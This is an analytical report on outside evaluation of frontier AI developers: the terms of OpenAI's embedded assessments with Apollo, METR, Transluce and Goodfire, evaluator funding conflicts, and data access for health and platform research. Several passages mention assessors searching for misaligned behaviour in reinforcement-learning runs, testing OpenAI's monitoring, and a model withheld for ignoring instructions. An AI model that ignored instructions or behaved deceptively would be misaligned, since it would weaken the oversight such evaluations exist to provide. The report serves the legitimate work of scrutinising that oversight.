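With 10,000 transcripts, $p$ is 0.03%. If OpenAI had run ten million such sessions, there could still have been about 3,000 attempts. Apollo can do better by searching for suspicious transcripts as well as sampling, and OpenAI will share with it the behaviour that OpenAI's own monitors have flagged. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed models and periods, so a clean result would not cover any others. METR faced the same limit in the summer.

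OpenAI words its plans with METR more tentatively, saying it "intends" to conduct two assessments. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. This would give METR more freedom than it had in August, when it worked from seven agreed questions. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring, as METR and Redwood did in the summer. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on this assessment.

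OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work will be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, according to Mother Jones. METR had written that outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's list for the run mentions checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR can use these to show that a model misbehaved and roughly when it started. To explain why, METR would probably also need the training code and tasks, since they determine which behaviour the training rewarded.

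Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than OpenAI's models. If those tests are poor at catching deception, passing them is little evidence that a model is honest. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the same models to look for problems that OpenAI's tests missed.

Goodfire's project is the least like an outside assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to debug training runs, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but if Goodfire assesses a model after helping to fix its training run, it will partly be judging its own work. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

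### What OpenAI can withhold, cut and approve

Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in some detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | OpenAI may withhold it for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable | Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Redactions | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
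| Models used only inside OpenAI | Apollo plans to report on internal use | Transluce may not publish results |
| Disclosing a disagreement | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what it could not assess | Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's answers, and can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, complains that the company has the "final say on much of what is being investigated". The published terms support this as far as access is concerned. OpenAI agreed the scope of each project and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who will handle trade secrets, though a company could also use it to keep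 out a known critic.

Transluce has editorial control and Apollo can publish its own conclusions, so the terms do not support a claim that OpenAI can veto a report. Both assessors say OpenAI has a right to "request" redactions. That right is probably stronger than the word suggests, because Transluce warns that redactions could limit its ability to share the full evidence, and UA.News reports that OpenAI can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. OpenAI can apparently remove the evidence for a conclusion it dislikes but not the conclusion itself, much as Anthropic can under its terms for METR.

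The exception is the ban on Transluce publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which amounts to a veto, agreed in advance, on every result about those models. OpenAI's testing contracts of 2025 had a similar rule, but it fits badly with a programme about models in training and internal use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of a version of its Astra model because it found the model unreliable and apt to ignore instructions. If Transluce had tested that model under these terms, it could have published the results only if OpenAI had released the model anyway. The rule therefore restricts publication most for the models that OpenAI considers least fit for release.

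Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can act on them. Transluce can also appeal to this committee, either directly or after raising a dispute with its contact at OpenAI and then with executives. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement with METR, for which nobody has reported a route of appeal. Transluce does not say whether the committee can overrule OpenAI's management on a redaction.

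### Four projects and one promise

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team. thezvi concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, though he calls the assessors well chosen and is glad the work is happening at all. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge AI companies signed in September, without mentioning what Altman had promised 17 days earlier. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

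In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary*, Apollo called for "employee-equivalent access", partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator that can see only the systems on an agreed list may not discover that the company also runs the model on a system with no monitor. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted narrower terms, but it insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. UA.News reports that Apollo regards the pilot as a first step towards broader access.

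OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors are getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

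Starting small has some advantages. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days over four months, all for one subject. A team with broad access to a large company could use up that time learning its way around. A short pilot also lets both sides discover which requests cause trouble before they sign a longer contract.

The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Transluce will document its working conditions against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for minimum operating conditions. Anthropic had also given METR broader access a month before OpenAI's announcement. Phases are only worth waiting for if later ones bring more access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not finalised the details. Nobody has announced when any assessor will have what Altman promised.

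The new terms should make narrow access less harmful in one respect. In the summer, METR could not follow up a researcher's remark about how OpenAI had trained its agents. If Transluce finds a similar lead, it can ask for the relevant records, and if OpenAI refuses, it can tell the public.

### Three dismissals in October

OpenAI was still finalising these contracts when it dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the news agency AFP on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newspaper also reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information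 with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, gave their account in an open letter to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety committees. They called on the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. They argued that their abrupt dismissal could create uncertainty among remaining staff and harm the culture that had let researchers raise concerns.

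OpenAI's research leaders responded in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the decision to fire the three researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They added that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They declined to go into detail because the company generally keeps employment matters private, and they thought a public exchange would not resolve anything.

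Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral. It is unclear from the public statements who is right, because they omit what information the three passed on, to whom, and which rule this broke.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators depend on conversations with staff to learn things that nobody has written down or that they would not think to request. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee may know, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, but has signed a confidentiality agreement and usually cannot be sure whether that fact counts as sensitive. When the rules are unclear, even staff who want to help will tend to say less than the company would have allowed, because they may lose their jobs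 for saying too much and risk nothing by saying too little.

An agreement can reduce this uncertainty by naming the people who may talk. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Selected employees get some protection, since they can show that the company wanted them to talk. The arrangement works poorly for anyone else who is worried about a manager, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before Apollo had heard the concern.

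Under the agreement, Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. If Apollo confirms this in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

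The rule is sensible because people misremember, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before it appears in print. A formal statement also commits the company in a way that an informal remark does not. But the request itself could expose the engineer. If only three approved employees work on monitoring, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned the gap. Apollo could protect its sources by including such questions in a long routine list, like the checklist METR sent to Anthropic in 2025.

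Protection for staff is the hardest part of an agreement to write. OpenAI's research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but the company's management decides whether a mistake was made in good faith. OpenAI's public statements about the October dismissals do little to show staff what they could be dismissed for. A contract could list the subjects that employees may discuss freely and those they may not, such as customer data. It could bar the company from punishing anyone for an answer within the permitted subjects, and let someone outside the management chain decide doubtful cases. Transluce can already turn to the Safety and Security Committee over redactions, but an engineer accused of telling Transluce too much would have a greater need for someone outside that chain.

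## Who pays the evaluator and what payment buys

Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its outside evaluators. Accenture is a consulting company that also uses and sells Anthropic's products. METR takes no fee for its assessments and relies on donors, but it accepts free access to models.

### Accenture's contract and its other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This is a spending forecast, not a contract price, so it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Claude. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement allows Accenture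 to work for other developers and Anthropic to add other evaluators.

Anthropic presents direct payment as temporary. It cites the urgency of the work, but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The deal runs for three years, and the companies did not disclose its financial terms, Szkutak (2025) reports in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. Accenture also offers Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. It is a customer as well, with the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to Stanciuc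 (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

If Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, finds that Claude's safeguards fail, its report could put off clients to whom other Accenture consultants are recommending Claude. Faculty's staff know what else their employer sells, so nobody would have to tell them to go easy. Accenture has some protection against this pressure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. A client who gives up on Claude may therefore still hire Accenture. Accenture is also large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small evaluator with one paying client might not survive such a loss.

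Anthropic says Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That seems right, but Accenture gained much of that experience through the commercial work that creates the conflict of interest.

### METR's donors

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens (credits for using their models). According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction, and it relies on "a wide range of independent donors".

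In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which it will spend on risk assessments, incident investigations and research, among other things. The total is about four times METR's share of an earlier grant. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

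Despite these rules, AFP reports that some critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers only part of the criticism, because an investor in Anthropic is usually neither an executive nor an employee, yet gains if the company does well. To judge the rest, one would need to know how much of the $71 million came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

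### How access can influence an evaluator that takes no fee

METR used about $400,000 in free credits when it investigated OpenAI's agents. That is about 0.6% of $71 million, so METR could afford to pay for its use of released models. But METR can't use donations to buy access to an unreleased model if the company refuses.

Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to include a criticism in a report. Let $b$ be the value it places on the public knowing about the problem, $V$ the value of its future access to the company, and $d$ the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. If it weighs only these things, it will leave the criticism out when

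$$b < dV$$

Suppose the evaluator hopes to do ten more projects with the company and thinks a harsh remark would add five percentage points to the chance of losing them all. Publishing the remark would then lose it half a project on average. Reporting that the company's monitors don't work is worth that loss, but reporting careless record-keeping may not be. The evaluator can therefore keep its main conclusions honest and still leave out many small criticisms. METR's account of its pilot with four companies fits this pattern, since METR stood by its conclusions but admitted omitting some unflattering claims that were weak or marginal.

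If the company also pays a fee of $F$ and gives the evaluator's parent company other business worth $C$, the criticism must be worth more than $d(V+F+C)$. METR has no fee to lose, but its $V$ is probably large because its most important assessments depend on access.

The risk $d$ may be small for a well-known evaluator. If Anthropic ended METR's access just after a critical report, journalists would probably notice. METR could also continue its other work. *Why donate?* gives three examples of what donations have produced, and only the pilot with four companies relied on confidential access. The others are a study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete and a trial of how AI affects experienced programmers.

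### The evaluators' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the evaluators' open letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at publication. Besides Hinton, they include people from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and non-profit evaluators, according to 东方财富网's *百余名专家联名呼吁* (2026).

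The first condition is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The two arrangements measure up to its parts as follows:

| Condition | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Met | Met |
| No other significant commercial business with the company | Not met | Met, as far as is known |
| No payment or other reward that depends on the findings | Anthropic pays, but nobody has reported such a term | No payment, but Anthropic can presumably end METR's access |
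| Evaluator has full editorial control | More limited publication rights than METR | No veto by Anthropic, but it can require redactions |
| Evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest | The business partnership is public | METR discloses that it takes access and credits |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also compares the joint business group with the condition on commercial ties. I can't see how a three-year partnership with 30,000 trained staff would not count as significant. Anthropic's own standard is whether an evaluator depends on the company financially or operationally. Accenture can meet that more easily, because a large business can earn a lot from a client without depending on it.

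The letter's third test is harder to apply to access. If Anthropic gave SecureBio more access because it liked SecureBio's current review, it would be rewarding the findings, even though no money changed hands. Such a reward would be harder to give if the criteria for more access were set before the review started.

The letter's condition on ownership covers companies that own evaluators, but it doesn't specifically mention evaluators who own shares in companies. Anthropic's standard bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Both rules are needed. Someone who leaves an AI company to join an evaluator may keep shares in the old employer, and a critical report could then reduce the value of their savings.

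People do move between these organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticises the Forum itself. Bak-Coleman argues that most of its members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. He points out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

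Overlapping careers are common in a small field and don't show that anyone has changed a finding. But they make agreement between two evaluators less reassuring, because the two may share donors and assumptions. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might favour alarming results, while donors who own shares in AI companies might prefer mild ones. The Forum's members also have an interest in the letter's conditions, since a ban on commercial ties excludes large consultancies that might compete with them for the work. I think the ban is right anyway, but it leaves fewer organisations to choose from. AFP reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has already warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

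Another of the letter's conditions is that companies embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If Anthropic asked METR and Accenture to test the same safeguard separately, readers could compare an evaluator it pays with one it doesn't. A difference in their conclusions would show where to look more closely, though it would not prove that money was the cause.

### Pooling the developers' money

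Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developers arguably ought to pay for most evaluation because they gain most from advanced AI. The researchers also warn that evaluators who need repeat business from developers have a reason to produce favourable results. One way to address both points is to make developers pay but let someone else choose the evaluator.

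Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about financial dependence. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, so the comparison applies especially to Accenture. The article considers philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support large-scale evaluation. METR's $71 million shows that donors can support a prominent evaluator generously, but a less famous one might struggle to attract them.

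If four companies contribute equally to a fund, one that leaves in anger takes a quarter of the budget, whereas a sole client would take all of it. Evaluators could therefore criticise any one company more freely. Pooling helps less when all the contributors want the same thing, such as tests that take up less of their staff's time.

Developers already contribute to pooled funds for safety research, such as the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and the UK-led Alignment Project. The number of donors alone does not reveal how independent the researchers are in either case. That depends on four of the backers' rights:

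- **Choosing grantees.** A company with a vote could pass over its critics.
- **Seeing applications.** A company could learn about unpublished ideas, including those the fund rejects, or about a planned test of its own models.
- **Receiving results early.** A company could use the time to fix a fault, but also to prepare a reply or get ahead of competitors.
- **Using the data.** A company could train on the data or use it to choose between experimental models.

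A fund can deny its backers all four rights. Outside reviewers can read the applications and choose the grantees, who then keep their data and release their results to everyone at once. But if grantees find a dangerous flaw in a model, they should tell its developer first, whether or not that developer contributed to the fund.

### What should a funder get for its money?

One argument for giving funders access is accountability, since a funder that never sees the work may not know whether it has paid for anything useful. Thurnherr and colleagues note that grants can make quality control harder when a public funder doesn't know enough about how the grantee developed an evaluation. The worry is reasonable, as Epoch eventually had to correct errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Access lets a funder check quality, but the funder may not do so. OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath solutions,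 yet the errors lasted until June 2026.

Funders can also make research more relevant. OpenAI paid METR no fee, but it improved the summer investigation by adding a question about the design of ExploitGym. But a funder can suggest a question at the start without having any right to the answers or data.

Commissioned work normally belongs to the client, but the parties can agree otherwise. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 without acquiring the benchmark. A developer that pays for an outside evaluation is also buying credibility, and owning the test reduces that credibility. OpenAI's score of 25% on FrontierMath would have persuaded more people if OpenAI had not had access to the problems.

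Opponents of access fear that a funder will publish only the results it likes. The cases support this fear but suggest payment isn't the main cause. METR took no fee for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, yet Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath but had no veto over the scores. The power to block publication came mostly from control over secrets, so banning fees would not remove it.

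A developer that has the test questions can also train its model on them. The FrontierMath scores don't show whether OpenAI gained from its access. The resulting doubt hurts even an honest developer, which can't easily prove that it kept its promise.

OpenAI's advantage over its competitors is easier to establish, since only OpenAI could practise on FrontierMath. This was unfair to competitors whose scores appeared beside OpenAI's, even though one of Anthropic's models later led the benchmark.

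A funder's access to data can also harm contributors. I find this objection the most convincing because it holds even if the funder never misuses the data. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath without knowing about OpenAI's involvement lost the chance to refuse. The risk could be worse for a developer's own staff. If the developer paid for an embedded evaluation and had a right to all its data, it could ask for the notes of confidential interviews and find out which employee had complained.

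A developer has good reasons to see some of the data. For example, it needs the prompt that defeats a safeguard in order to repair the safeguard, whether or not it paid for the evaluation. Payment does give a funder a good claim to know how its money was spent, but showing that takes much less information.

### Checking the spending without seeing the test

Checking the spending means finding out whether the evaluator did the promised work, to the promised standard, at a reasonable cost. The checker needs payroll records, invoices and some evidence of quality. It may have to see a few test questions to judge them, but the funder doesn't. An intermediary bound by confidentiality to both sides can do the checking:

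1. The funder and the evaluator agree on a budget, a deadline and a standard of quality before work begins.
2. The funder pays the intermediary, which releases the money in stages.
3. The intermediary inspects the accounts and asks outside specialists to examine a random sample of the work.
4. It tells the funder how much the evaluator spent, whether the work is complete and how many faults the specialists found. It does not pass on the questions or transcripts.
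5. The evaluator publishes its results to the funder and everyone else at the same time.

A small sample could have worked well for FrontierMath. Suppose an intermediary had picked ten problems at random while 42% contained errors, and that the specialists would have spotted only half of the errors. Each problem then had a 21% chance of revealing a fault. The chance of finding no faults at all would have been

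$$(1-0.21)^{10} \approx 0.09$$

OpenAI would have had about a 91% chance of learning that something was wrong without seeing any of the problems. The hardest ones might have taken the specialists days, but ten problems is little work compared with writing 300.

An intermediary can also handle the test itself. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their internal evaluations to outside organisations, which would run them on different companies' models, keep the tests private and share the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily. Crash tests have an advantage over AI tests, though, because an AI model can memorise a test that appears in its training data.

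Someone has to pay the intermediary too. If the funder hires it and can replace it the following year, the intermediary has the same reason to please the funder that the evaluator had. The funder and the evaluator could instead choose it jointly for a fixed term, or a public body could appoint it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments accredit evaluators and broker their relationships with AI companies. The intermediary would also see confidential material, which would give hackers another target.

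An intermediary that handles only money also cannot get an evaluator into a company. If a pooled fund paid all of Accenture's evaluation costs, Accenture would no longer depend on Anthropic for evaluation fees, but it would still have its other business with Anthropic, and Anthropic would still decide whether to let Accenture's evaluators in.

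## Records of patients and platform users

A company can negotiate the terms on which outside evaluators see its confidential information, but patients and platform users usually can't do the same for the records about them. For example, when Anthropic restricts what METR can do with customer data, it decides on its customers' behalf.

The beneficiaries of a funded programme may have even less say. A sick person is unlikely to refuse treatment over a data clause, and a clinic that needs the funder's money may not argue hard for the patient.

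A leak also harms people outside the agreement, such as a patient whose HIV result gets out. The patient can't make the result secret again, whereas an evaluator can replace a leaked test question.

Keeping records closed can also hurt the people they describe. If an AI tool gives clinicians bad advice, the evidence is in the patients' records, and patients have the most to gain from someone finding it.

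### The Penda Health study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows a green light if the model flags no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician has to acknowledge.

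Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the tool logged warnings that they could not see. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without.

The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, so the paper's figure is probably a minor typo with two digits swapped.

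A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits.

The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

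Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 38% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

A later randomised trial measured patients' health more directly. It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics, according to the medical site epocrates, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points better with the tool to 0.8 points worse. Accounting for each clinician treating many patients would widen it somewhat. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*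 reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions.

Individual cases can give a more favourable impression. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinical officer says the tool helped her detect an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Her account may well be right, but one case can't show how often the tool helps or whether it sometimes distracts clinicians from other problems.

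### Who saw the Kenyan patients' data

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, helped analyse it and write it up, and advised Penda on developing the tool. It also selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, ten for Penda and one for Nairobi County.

| Form of the data | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Identifiable: names, phone numbers, full medical records | Penda, whose staff treated and phoned the patients and removed identifiers from the research data |
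| De-identified: notes on individual visits | The research team and, for 5,666 visits, the 108 physicians. OpenAI's systems also processed notes while the tool was running |
| Aggregate: error rates and outcomes for each group | Everyone, in the published paper |

Penda trained clinicians not to write names in their notes, and its data team then checked the notes for the study, removing possible identifiers from about 5 in every 10,000. But the tool answered in under three seconds on average, so nobody could have checked the live notes by hand before they went to OpenAI. Unless software removed the identifiers, a few probably reached OpenAI, in about 20 notes across the whole study if each visit produced one note.

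Patients had signed Penda's general consent form, which Korom and colleagues describe as covering follow-up calls and the use of data without identifiers for research. An ethics committee decided the study needed no further consent because it used routine data without identifiers and patients received the care they would have had anyway. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the rollout ended. None did, which could mean that they were content or that few knew about the study.

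The researchers excluded 11,664 otherwise eligible visits because the patients had not agreed to the consent form. But OpenAI writes that the tool runs during every visit, so those patients' notes presumably still went to its model.

Penda and OpenAI do not appear to have published their contract or the amount OpenAI paid, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI kept the live notes, whether its staff could read them, or whether it could use them for anything besides answering the clinician. Korom and colleagues published their analysis code but, understandably, not the raw data, for privacy reasons. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the analysis of a study whose funder also made the model.

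### Social Science One

Social Science One, launched in 2018, tried to keep Facebook from choosing or paying the researchers who used its data. Academics applied to study the company's effect on democracy. Facebook supplied the data, and foundations funded the grants through the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit.

Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019) describes how the company was removing identifying details and giving researchers access only through a secure portal. The company had reason to be careful, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users through an academic's app.

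Facebook was also testing differential privacy, which means adding random noise so that the published figures look almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. In its basic form, a method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of outputs $S$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise.

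The main dataset recorded how often people had viewed, shared or liked links. Although the links were public, an exact count for a small group could reveal what one member had read, so the counts included noise. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by about 10. That hardly matters if 20,000 people shared an article, but if only 20 people in one age group shared it, the published figure could easily be 10 or 30. Researchers could still study popular stories, but would learn much less about small groups.

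Reaching this point took longer than planned. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the technical challenge was greater than it had anticipated, although close to 20 employees were working on it. In August 2019, the funders complained that the 83 chosen scholars had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect", according to Reuters' *Facebook given a deadline to provide researchers with data* (2019).

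The funders gave Facebook until 30 September to provide the data and recommended winding the project down if it missed the deadline. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) announced that the council would stop reviewing applications but pay existing grants in full, whether or not the data arrived. This was fair to the researchers, but the funders had little power over Facebook because their money went to academics.

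The project continued without the foundations. In a joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook thanked them for their "initial support" and promised that researchers would keep getting data. But Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* says that after 18 months Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

Facebook announced a data release in February 2020, more than four months after the deadline. Facebook (2020) said it had spent over $11 million on the work and was the project's largest contributor, so part of the delay came from work to protect users. But only Facebook knew how hard that work was, and the funders could not easily tell how much of the delay was necessary.

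### Meta's 2020 election studies

For its next large project, on the 2020 US election, Facebook, now Meta, promised to seek the "explicit, informed consent" of participants (Facebook, 2020). It also said that the researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals, and that other academics could check the work on de-identified data. The first survey reached 309,243 consenting users, according to *Survey Questionnaires* (2023).

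Meta also invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison to watch the collaboration and comment publicly. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta", as an interviewer quotes him in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

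Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. His example of Meta's influence is that its researchers expected experiments with changes to users' feeds to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines an argument against regulation. Changing the order need not alter any result, so neither advance registration nor data checks would reveal this kind of influence, which Wagner saw by sitting in on the meetings.

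The academics needed permission from both the users and Meta. More than 300,000 users had agreed to take part, but Meta could still have refused to share their data. In Europe, a law now lets a regulator overrule such a refusal.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these companies must give approved researchers internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) reports. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* outlines the procedure, which, together with the conditions in the Act, works as follows:

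1. A researcher at a research organisation checks whether public data would be enough. If not, the researcher applies through an EU portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator.
2. The application must disclose who funds the research and show that the researcher is independent of commercial interests. It must also explain why the data are necessary and how the researcher will protect them, and promise free publication of the results.
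3. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides. For most of the largest companies this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A regulator in the researcher's own country can give a first opinion.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out the data and the conditions of access. It can require the researcher to work in a secure environment, where the researcher can analyse records without taking them away.
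5. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the two sides can try mediation.
6. The researcher gets access. The regulator can end it if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

Researchers must name their funder, but the funder gains no right to the data. A company can pay for research under these rules only if the researcher can still show independence from commercial interests. The seven OpenAI co-authors on the Penda paper would probably fail that test because they work for the company that made the model. In any case, the Act doesn't cover clinics' records.

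Nobody asks the platform's users for permission. The regulator must weigh their privacy, and EU data protection law still applies. These protections are weaker than the consent Meta obtained, but requiring consent could skew the results, because people who agree to take part in a study may differ from those who don't. Research on harassment or illegal content would also be hard to do if it needed the harassers' consent.

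The system has started slowly. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most for data from social media platforms, and were still assessing them. Matheson, writing some time after February, says the Irish regulator had not yet ordered a company to provide data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their rejected application so that others can avoid the same problems. No regulator appears to have announced a successful request yet.

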